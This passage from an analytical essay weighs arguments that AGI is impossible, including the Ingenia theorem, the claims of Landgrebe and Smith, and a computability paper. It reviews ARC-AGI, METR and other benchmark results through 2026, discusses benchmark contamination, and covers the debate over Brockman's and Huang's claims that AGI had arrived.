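- |Bₛ|/|B| is therefore the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like.
- ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat chance. It may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.
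- K is the amount of memory she has for storing the program.

This requirement is very weak. Suppose that half of all behaviours are human-like in every situation, n is 100 and the margin is 1/n². A program that behaved like a human 50.01% of the time would meet it. Dr Ingenia's method does not have to find such a program every time, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than 1 divided by a fixed power of n. According to the Ingenia theorem, AI-by-Learning is still intractable.

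### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof shows that a fast solution to AI-by-Learning would also give a fast solution to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, a source produces pairs, each consisting of an n-digit string and a single digit. One of two cases is guaranteed to hold:

- **Perfect:** some efficient program of at most k digits always predicts the single digit from the string.
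- **Chance:** no program of at most k digits is right more often than ½ + 1/2^(nᶜ), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If n is 10,000 and c is ½, the allowance above ½ is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

The task is to work out which case holds. This sounds easy, because the cases are so different. But the pairs do not reveal the program that produced them, and failing to find a short program does not show that there isn't one. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that the problem is NP-hard. The reduction then runs as follows:

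1. Suppose that some fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its n-digit strings as situations, its single digits as behaviours and k as the memory limit K. There are two possible behaviours, so chance is 50%.
3. Run M on pairs from the source. In the Perfect case a good program exists, so M has a reasonable chance of finding one that clearly beats 50%.
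4. Run M many more times. If it succeeds in 1% of runs, a thousand runs will all fail only about once in 23,000 attempts.
5. Test each program that M produces on fresh pairs, and keep the most accurate.
6. If that program clearly beats 50%, the Perfect case holds, because no program of the permitted size could do so in the Chance case. Otherwise, the Chance case almost certainly holds.
7. Every step is fast, so this would be a fast solution to an NP-hard problem. If no such solution exists, neither does M.

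Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which seems human-like in casual tests but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They say anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. They also reject the idea of building a mind piece by piece, because quickly building and joining the pieces would be a fast way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out.

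### Human behaviour is not an arbitrary distribution

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the step that applies M to Perfect-vs-Chance. M was supposed to be a method for learning how people behave, but the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance need not have anything to do with people. M could therefore fail on them and still succeed on human behaviour without contradiction. The journal that published the theorem, *Computational Brain & Behavior*, published his rebuttal in 2026.

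The appendix to the proof closes this gap by requiring M to work "regardless of the distribution". The logic is then sound, but it shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that an efficient program can produce. Computer scientists have known roughly that since the 1980s. Human behaviour is one particular, highly structured distribution. For example, people mostly speak in grammatical sentences, and chess players mostly make legal moves.

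Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one about the satisfiability problem, where the task is to make each variable on a list true or false so that a set of conditions all hold. The problem is NP-hard in general, but a fast program can always solve it if each condition involves only two variables. So the NP-hardness of the general problem is not enough to show that a particular set of conditions is intractable.

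The same reasoning would also show that programs cannot learn tasks they have already learned. The only fact the proof uses about D is that a fast program can draw samples from it. One could therefore replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and conclude that no program can learn to classify the photographs, which a neural network learned to do in 2012. Because ImageNet is a fixed collection and intractability is about what happens as n grows, a defender of the theorem might reject this example. Guerzhoy has another that works for pictures of any size: deciding whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. A program only has to add up the brightness values and divide, yet the same reasoning would make this task unlearnable.

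Ordinary conversation also shows that the theorem does not fit human behaviour. Suppose the situations are typed questions and the behaviours are all possible strings of a hundred characters. Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, so a string picked at random has almost no chance of being a human-like reply. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" would easily do better, because people give this answer to a fair share of questions. The program is not intelligent, but it meets the standard that the theorem is supposed to prove intractable. A higher standard might still be intractable for human behaviour, but nobody has proved that.

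This also undermines the argument from ideal conditions. Perfect data makes Dr Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but having to succeed on every distribution makes it much harder. Building AGI could therefore be easier than her task.

### Barriers to repairing the proof

A repaired proof would have to show that human behaviour in particular is hard to learn. This requires a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers it important that the proof covers only distributions that a fast program can sample. But these can still include distributions of strings that no person would ever produce, and of outputs from cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data so thoroughly that nobody knows a practical way to recover the input.

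A repaired proof would have to identify a part of human behaviour that is both unlearnable and important for general intelligence. Someone might look among the complicated procedures people can carry out with pen and paper, such as encrypting a message with a one-time pad, a secret random key as long as the message. But neither a program nor another person could learn to predict the encrypted text without the key, so this example does not show a weakness of AI. How hard a procedure is to learn also depends on whether the data include the person's working, since written steps can make it easier, as they did for small transformers.

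Inductive bias is another barrier to such a proof. Convolutional networks, the type that succeeded on ImageNet, look for the same small patterns in every part of a picture. This suits photographs, because a cat looks much the same in any corner. A suitable bias can make a problem manageable even when a blind search would be hopeless. The original proof covers learners with every possible bias, but only because it requires them to succeed on every distribution. A proof about human behaviour alone would have to show that no bias makes that behaviour learnable. Guerzhoy accepts that engineers may never find the right biases for AGI, and does not claim to have proved that machine learning can produce it.

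The attempt was still useful because, as Guerzhoy points out in his survey of sceptical arguments, van Rooij and her colleagues stated their claim precisely enough for a critic to find the step that fails. Most arguments about the limits of AI are too vague to be checked this way.

Members of the group have not withdrawn the result. In a 2026 article for psychologists, they treat it as established and add that the Sun will die before machine learning produces AGI. They also argue that existing computational models of abilities such as reasoning and planning are either fast but limited to a narrow range of situations, or general but intractable. That may be true, but people reason and plan about a wide range of subjects, often in seconds. If thinking is computation, as the group assumes, then some method is both fast enough and general enough, and researchers have not yet found it.

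They also make an argument that does not depend on the theorem. According to Radboud University, where van Rooij works, they compare AI models with tide tables, which people used to predict the tides long before they understood what caused them. The comparison is a good reason not to treat a language model as an explanation of the human mind. But the tables gave useful predictions without explaining anything, so the comparison is a poor reason to doubt that software could match human abilities.

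### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith make a broader claim in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which appeared in 2022 and in a second edition in 2025. They argue that AGI is impossible on any computer, however fast, because computers can only carry out mathematical models and nobody can construct an adequate model of human intelligence. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs the argument in roughly these steps:

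1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to write software that emulates the human brain and its cognition.
2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. The brain is a complex system.
4. It is mathematically impossible to model a complex system well enough to predict its behaviour.
5. Therefore AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith define a complex system as one whose parts interact in ways that change over time and depend on context. It exchanges energy with its surroundings and has no fixed set of possible states. Brains, societies and turbulent water are examples. They contrast these with "logic systems", whose behaviour follows explicit equations. Rapaport objects that the book comes close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model predictively. Step 4 then follows almost automatically, but it is no longer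 obvious that human thinking is a complex system in this sense.

### Ergodicity and the shrinking fortune

The formal core of the argument is ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Throwing dice is ergodic, since a million throws of one die and one throw each of a million dice both average about 3.5.

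Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble taken from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is equally likely to be multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average of these two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins one round and loses the next has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original amount, a loss of about 5% a round. In a long game, nearly every player wins close to half the rounds and so ends up with almost nothing. The table shows what happens to players who start with $100.

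| Rounds | Average over all possible games | Player with equal wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110 | $90 |
| 10 | $163 | $59 |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 |

After 100 rounds, only about 14% of players have more than they started with. A few enormous fortunes account for the high average.

Landgrebe and Smith apply this idea to machine learning. A system that does well on its training examples can be expected to keep doing well only if new situations come from the same distribution. They argue that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that are not ergodic, so no sample of past behaviour, however large, can guarantee good performance in the future.

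They are right about the guarantee, but a system can work without one. The gamble also shows that a non-ergodic process can be very easy to model, since two numbers and a coin describe it completely. A program that recorded only players' wealth would find no stable average, but it would soon find the constant factors 1.5 and 0.6 if it recorded the factor by which each player's wealth changed in each round.

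Landgrebe and Smith say that this simple example does not generalise to real complex systems, because those systems lack such recurring patterns. Their argument therefore depends mainly on this further claim, which is too strong as a description of the world people live in. Languages change, but nearly all of last year's words still have the same meanings, and dropped objects still fall. The remaining questions are how much of human life is regular enough to learn from and how well a system can handle the rest.

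### Their objections to the simulation argument

The simulation argument, which infers from the physics of the brain that some program has human-level intelligence, seems to contradict Landgrebe and Smith directly. They are strict materialists, so they can't reply that the mind is non-physical, and they attack the argument in other ways.

One objection is that Deutsch's principle is only a conjecture. Another is that modern physics has only incomplete models of nature, which mostly suit artificial or idealised settings. But a gap in the argument for AGI is not evidence that AGI is impossible, and neither objection includes an example of a brain process that a computer could not simulate.

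They also object that a simulation would need information nobody could obtain, including the right equations, the starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, and the surroundings that the brain constantly responds to. This is a serious practical problem for anyone who wants to copy a particular brain atom by atom. But Landgrebe and Smith say explicitly that they do not claim the brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if someone knew them. Their objection therefore concerns what people can find out, and leaves open whether a suitable program exists.

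Their remaining objection is that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one of the many courses a brain's activity could take, and would not predict an open environment. But a brain doesn't predict an open environment either. A simulated engineer that could solve problems and learn new skills as well as the original would have general intelligence, even though it could not forecast everything that might happen to it.

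### Impossible, or only unknown?

Rapaport argues that the book confuses two meanings of "cannot". One is that people do not currently know how to model complex systems, and the other is that no method for doing so can exist. The book claims the second and gives the halting problem as an example of that kind of impossibility, but it contains no comparable proof about complex systems. Its detailed evidence is about the failures of known types of model.

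To rule out unknown types, the book says that a solution would require discoveries even more far-reaching than calculus, and it cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such discoveries. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus, but their descendants invented it. He also quotes a textbook on complex systems that the book itself cites. The textbook rejects the idea that such systems are incomprehensible and describes them as algorithmic.

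The book comes closest to a proof when it argues that even an approximate model must fail because its predictions will diverge from reality exponentially fast. Rapaport interprets this as a point about NP problems, but it sounds more like a point about chaos. Weather forecasters deal with this problem every day by taking new measurements and starting again, which keeps short forecasts useful. An agent that keeps observing its surroundings can correct itself in the same way, so its model doesn't have to stay accurate for long.

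### Coping without a complete model

Even if nobody ever models a complex system completely, this would rule out AGI only if general intelligence required such a model. People are strong evidence that it does not, since they run shops and settle family arguments without a complete mathematical model of the economy or their family. Landgrebe and Smith themselves write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence.

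Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a brain can simply respond, whereas a computer can only carry out a mathematical model. A program must consist of exact rules, but rules for acting in an environment are not the same as a model that predicts it. According to Rapaport, Landgrebe and Smith call turbulence one of the simplest kinds of complex system and say that nobody can compute its flows. Yet an autopilot can keep an aircraft level in turbulent air by measuring each deviation and moving the controls to reduce it. This narrow skill does not show that software can have general intelligence, but it does show that software can cope with a system whose behaviour its makers cannot predict in detail.

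AGI's builders might not need a complete model of the brain either, since evolution produced brains without one. Rapaport also distinguishes emulation, which reproduces how a system works inside, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. A program could simulate human intelligence by a method quite different from the brain's. It would not have to match any particular person, only fall within the range of human abilities.

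Rapaport also argues that incomplete models can be better than complete ones. A hot-air balloonist could in principle describe the motion of every atom of gas in the balloon, but nearly all of that information would get in the way of flying it. Landgrebe and Smith hold machines to a much higher standard. Their book says self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof can provide, although human drivers have never had it. It also gives examples of how a program with an inadequate model might fail, such as asking a routine question in response to a cry for help or missing a pun, but people sometimes make the same mistakes.

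Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who thinks that a ladder is the only way to reach the Moon and that no ladder could be long enough. There might be another way, such as a rocket. This is a good answer to a claim of impossibility, but it does not show that anyone can build general AI another way. Rapaport leaves open how complete a model has to be before a system can act as well as a person in the real world.

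Some of the book's claims have become easier to test since 2022. One is that nobody can even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Language models still make mistakes, so they do not yet respond appropriately in every conversation. But they can now hold long, sensible conversations about a huge range of subjects, and they learned to do so largely from samples of past language, so people have clearly begun to collect useful data.

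In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith predicted that tests with new and constantly changing data would show that machines cannot cope with token sequences absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, because AI wrote a proof of VP ≠ VNP when no such proof existed for it to learn from. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, so a new proof is a less demanding test than an unfamiliar social situation. That distinction would be reasonable, but it would make the prediction much weaker.

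In the second edition of the book, Landgrebe and Smith add an argument about practical intelligence, the largely unconscious skill behind much of what people do. They say that nobody could ever provide suitable training data for it. Written descriptions of such skills are certainly incomplete, but a robot can also generate data by attempting a task and recording what happens. This may be too slow or expensive, which would make practical intelligence hard to learn but not impossible to program.

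### Can a program do anything new?

*On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from December 2025, presents another argument that covers all software. It defines AGI as the ability to be creative in a field in a way that unlocks previously unknown "functional capabilities". Its main theorem is that an algorithm cannot demonstrate a functional capability it did not already contain. A program can combine and rearrange the capabilities it has, but the paper concludes that no program can be truly creative, and so none can be an AGI.

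This is close to Lovelace's objection. The phrase "already present" is ambiguous. If it means that the program could do the task at the start, the theorem is false, because an untrained neural network cannot play Go but can beat a champion after enough training. It might instead mean that everything the program later does follows from its original instructions and the data it receives. The theorem is then true, but it does not rule out general AI, because, as Turing pointed out, a program can still surprise the people who wrote it.

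The definition would also deny general intelligence to most people, since most adults never give any field a capability it lacked before. Even great discoveries usually combine existing ideas in new ways. If such combinations count as creative, a program could be creative too, and if they don't, few people are. Assuming that human creativity is not computable would separate people from machines, but Penrose tried and failed to establish this with Gödel's theorem.

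## Measuring the gap between narrow and general systems, 2019 to 2026

None of the attempted proofs shows that AGI is impossible, so the best remaining evidence is how existing systems perform. But a high score is hard to interpret, because a narrow system such as Deep Blue can get one. To measure generality, researchers need tests that a system cannot pass just because someone prepared it for them.

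### Chollet's measure

Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can raise a system's skill at a task as much as they like by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. For example, the Go program AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, while a professional who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000. Although the program ended up stronger, the professional gained far more skill per game.

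François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full formula is long, but for one task its core is roughly this ratio:

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how much the task demands beyond what practice has prepared the system for. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it gains from practice. The formula then averages over a range of tasks. It measures all three quantities by the lengths of programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly, which is also true of Legg and Hutter's measure.

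As a practical substitute, Chollet wrote a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grid is four by four, with four colours and some blank cells. The second grid fills the blanks so that every colour appears exactly once in each row and column. If a row of the new grid contains red, blue and green, its blank cell should be yellow.

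Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising one is little help with the others. The puzzles require only basic ideas, such as objects, symmetry and the difference between inside and outside, and no language or specialised knowledge.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

For five years, methods that were succeeding elsewhere did poorly on these puzzles (now called ARC-AGI-1). The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, using a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and the much more capable GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who attempted the original hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

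In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Unlike GPT-4o, o3 produced a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI had also trained it on the public ARC puzzles, so the format was not new to it.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles whose rules combine several steps. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the earlier set. At the end of 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6%. ARC Prize's *Results* shows Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% as of June 2026.

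| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 | 75.7% to 87.5% |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| June 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9% |

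A high score on the ARC puzzles is good evidence of general intelligence only when the system's makers did not design it for them. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network from 2025, has seven million adjustable numbers, about 25,000 times fewer than GPT-3. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize (2025), which is nine times GPT-4o's score. But it could only solve puzzles of the kind it was built for, while GPT-4o could hold a conversation and write software.

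### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games in March 2026. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, but isn't told what the actions do or how to win. In one game, one action turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, and the player has to discover that the goal is to copy a small picture in the corner. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had seen the effects of both actions by its sixth move but never worked out that it should use them to copy the picture. It scored 0% on that game.

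The scoring rule rewards players who learn quickly. If a typical successful person needs h actions to complete a level and the system needs a, the system's score for that level is about (h/a)², with a limit on the extra credit for using fewer actions than people. A system that takes 20 actions when a typical successful person takes 10 earns 25%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the score and the last is worth 5/15.

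The best of four leading models scored 0.5% at launch, according to the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The testers stopped a model once it had used about five times as many actions as people needed, so any level it completed was worth at least about 4%. The models therefore scored low because they failed almost every level, not because they completed levels slowly.

ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games depends on how the designers selected them. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two finished. The baseline for each level is a median that leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. The gap between people and models in the spring was still enormous, but smaller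 than the gap between 100% and 0.5%.

The gap closed within about five months. On 2 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves. With the second harness, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer on average. Once a leading model had learned a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even after they learned to win.

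This is a strong result about learning from little experience, which was Chollet's original concern. It does not show that Astra is as efficient as a person in every respect. The test counts only moves in the game, so a model can reason for as long as it likes before each one. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. The gap is far larger if Astra's running cost is compared with the cost of the electricity a brain uses, which is less than a tenth of a cent per game.

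### Why one model has two scores

The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model write notes for itself. When OpenAI examined the harness in July, it found that the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model kept only what it had written down. The harness also removed the oldest part of the game record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

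OpenAI's alternative keeps the private reasoning and summarises the conversation when it grows too long. These are ordinary settings in the company's own products. They raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it generated to about a sixth. For Astra, they mattered more than reasoning effort: with effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the harness that preserved its state, far above its best result in the standard harness.

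The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies because they are all tested under the same conditions, but the higher score better reflects what the finished product can do. The higher score is also fairer for comparison with people, who remember their plans from one move to the next. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness too. That is reasonable if AGI has to cope with poor conditions, but most human testers would probably do worse if they lost their memory after every move.

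Many reports exaggerated progress by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the outlet's earlier coverage on this point. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an eightfold rise in less than two months.

Some harnesses do much more than preserve memory. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes one that made existing models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened, and use it to plan. Claude models that had scored poorly by themselves reached 99% on the public games. This shows that the models already had much of the necessary ability, but people had supplied the strategy. Such strategies may not transfer. In an earlier trial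 by ARC Prize, a specialised harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

Later results confirm Astra's success. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% in the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard harness, 81.2%, but GPT-6.2 leads when each company chooses its own settings. Which model learns new games best therefore depends on the harness.

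### Longer tasks and easy questions

METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported a 27-hour horizon in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. That figure came from new, harder tasks, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

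Few employers would be satisfied with a worker who failed half the time, so METR has also estimated horizons at 80% reliability. These are much shorter. For the best model of March 2025, the 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, roughly a quarter of the 50% horizon. A simple curve with this property gives the chance of success on a task of length t, for a model with a 50% horizon of h, as:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + t/h)

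If the same curve applied to a model with a 27-hour horizon, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 7 hours and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR did not measure the 7-hour and 16-minute figures, and newer models may fail in a different pattern. Still, the example shows how a model can finish some tasks that take a person several days and yet be unsafe to leave unsupervised on short ones.

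Very easy questions show unreliability more directly. In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy but at least one model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted only if the model answered it correctly every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions.

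If each model had failed on a fixed set of questions, repeating them would have made no difference. Much of the fall must therefore come from questions that a model gets right on some occasions, or in some versions, and wrong on others. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes errors at random has only an 86% chance of getting five answers in a row right. People make careless errors too, but they can often notice and correct them.

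Vision was the weakest area, accounting for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text, probably because a model that has misread a picture reasons from the wrong facts. ARC grids look like pictures to people, but the harness gives models each frame as text, so a perfect ARC score requires little visual perception.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. The AutomationBench score is more than twice Sol's 18.1%. However, the two models scored almost the same, 61.2 and 60.9, on a broad index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, so the large gain on ARC-AGI-3 did not come with similar gains everywhere else.

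### Learning on the job and working in homes

Most AI models' weights stay fixed while people use them, so the models don't learn from their work the way a human apprentice does. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how well a system can perform without changing its weights during a game. The system runs an open model on limited hardware with no internet access. It tries short series of actions and records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. It scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard, though Frieder built the system for this competition and used specially trained weights in one submission.

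Astra also writes itself notes in a compressed notation that it invents for each game. One note listed, in order, which mechanisms to extend and which to retract. OpenAI has applied the same approach to programming, where Astra can keep notes through a long project and search its earlier work.

A system that uses notes from its experience to perform better is learning by any ordinary standard. But notes are a limited way to store a skill. A violinist cannot write down everything that years of practice have changed, and a system that depends on notes has to find the right one when it needs it. ARC-AGI-3 does not show how serious these limits are, because its designers meant each game to take people about 20 minutes. No result in the series shows whether a system could start a new profession and keep improving for a year.

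Robots face a harder version of the same problem, because they need movement skills as well as knowledge. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model in homes that were not in its training data. Its robots could put dishes in a sink or tidy a bedroom, though not reliably. After training in about a hundred homes, the model did about as well in a new home as a version that had also trained there. This suggests that variety in the training data can replace practice in a particular house. The robots attempted only a short list of chores, and the result is too old to reveal much about the best robots of late 2026, but it does show that the difficulty Moravec described was not a fixed barrier.

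### Leaked answers and training for the test

Sceptics argue that many scores are high simply because the models have seen the answers. Landgrebe and Smith cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models had reached about 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that models from several companies could reproduce some official solutions from memory.

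Faulty tests lower a model's score by rejecting correct work, while memorised solutions raise it, so nobody could tell how much of an 80% score came from skill. The 59.4% figure applies only to problems the model had trouble with, so it does not mean that most of the benchmark was faulty.

Models score lower on newly written tests. When SWE-bench Pro appeared, with private code and longer problems, leading models solved about 23% of it, while similar models solved over 70% of the older test. Some of that difference is because the new problems are harder. OpenAI made a closer comparison with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software weaknesses into working attacks.

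| Model | Original ExploitBench | Weaknesses from June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

The perfect score overstated Astra's ability to handle new cases. The recent weaknesses may also be harder to exploit, so memorized answers may not explain the whole drop in its score. But Astra did far better than Sol on these weaknesses, and leaked answers can't easily explain that lead. The newer test therefore lowers the estimate of Astra's ability but supports the claim that it improved.

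Keeping the questions secret does not fully solve the problem. ARC Prize found that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC colour for each number in its reasoning, although nobody had told it that it was doing an ARC puzzle or what the numbers meant. It had evidently learned about the format in training. A company can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results. The hidden puzzles will then mostly resemble ones the model has trained on, even if none has leaked. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it.

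Selective reporting can raise scores without any training. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, and chance typically moves each score by about two points. If the company publishes only the best score, that score will be about three points too high on average. Landgrebe and Smith cite evidence that some companies did this on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Small differences between published scores are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

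Landgrebe and Smith are right that such problems make scores weaker evidence of ability, but the problems do not explain all the results. ARC-AGI-3's hidden games were designed to be unlike its public ones, and leading models went from failing nearly every level to completing nearly all of them. Training on similar games may have helped, but a model that can apply that practice to games with unfamiliar rules has learned something more general than a list of answers.

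### What a beaten test proves

A system that passes a test disproves any claim that software cannot do what the test requires. Astra's result shows that software can discover the rules and goal of a small, unfamiliar game from a few dozen moves. This is an advance on Deep Blue, whose programmers had to supply the rules of chess.

How far the result generalises depends on how well success on the test predicts success elsewhere. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. For example, in November 2026 Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Its skill at one test helped little with the other, even though both have the same designers and similar coloured grids. Astra's near-perfect scores on both are better evidence of generality than either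 score alone, but the tests don't measure whether Astra could cope with vague goals, changing rules or people who mislead it.

Scores also depend on how designers choose their questions. ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current models, and Kelly and colleagues began with known failures. A very low first score on such a test shows that a weakness exists, but not how many others there are. Companies then work on the weakness, and the score rises. ARC-AGI-1 remained hard for models for five years, ARC-AGI-2 for no more than fifteen months and ARC-AGI-3 for about five months. Developers are fixing known weaknesses faster, but this trend doesn't show how many weaknesses remain.

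Chollet has proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, *Humanity's First Exam* shows that the gap was still open in November 2026, though it was narrow on questions that people can answer at a desk. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require genuinely new ideas. If most people cannot produce such ideas either, a low score will no longer be evidence that AI lacks something ordinary human intelligence has.

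## The dispute over whether general AI has arrived, 2025 to 2026

After testing GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize called the model meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. The president of OpenAI and the head of Nvidia were less cautious.

### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. At a briefing for reporters, Greg Brockman said of AGI's arrival, "I think it might be about this model", and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

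Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes another account of the briefing, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that no contract depended on the term any longer, as OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once had. He described AGI instead as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, conducted before the launch, he was vaguer about the date, saying he expected either the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross "most people's AGI threshold". He did not say where that threshold was.

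Huang dropped his earlier qualifications on Sunday 6 September, when he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas, and that Nvidia, which supplied the chips, had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. His financial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it does not make the claim false.

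Huang had already declared AGI in March on Lex Fridman's podcast, where Fridman's test was whether an AI could start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). The September post did not mention this test. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, quotes the analyst Gil Luria, who called the idea hypothetical until one person with an AI model, or an AI agent alone, builds such a business.

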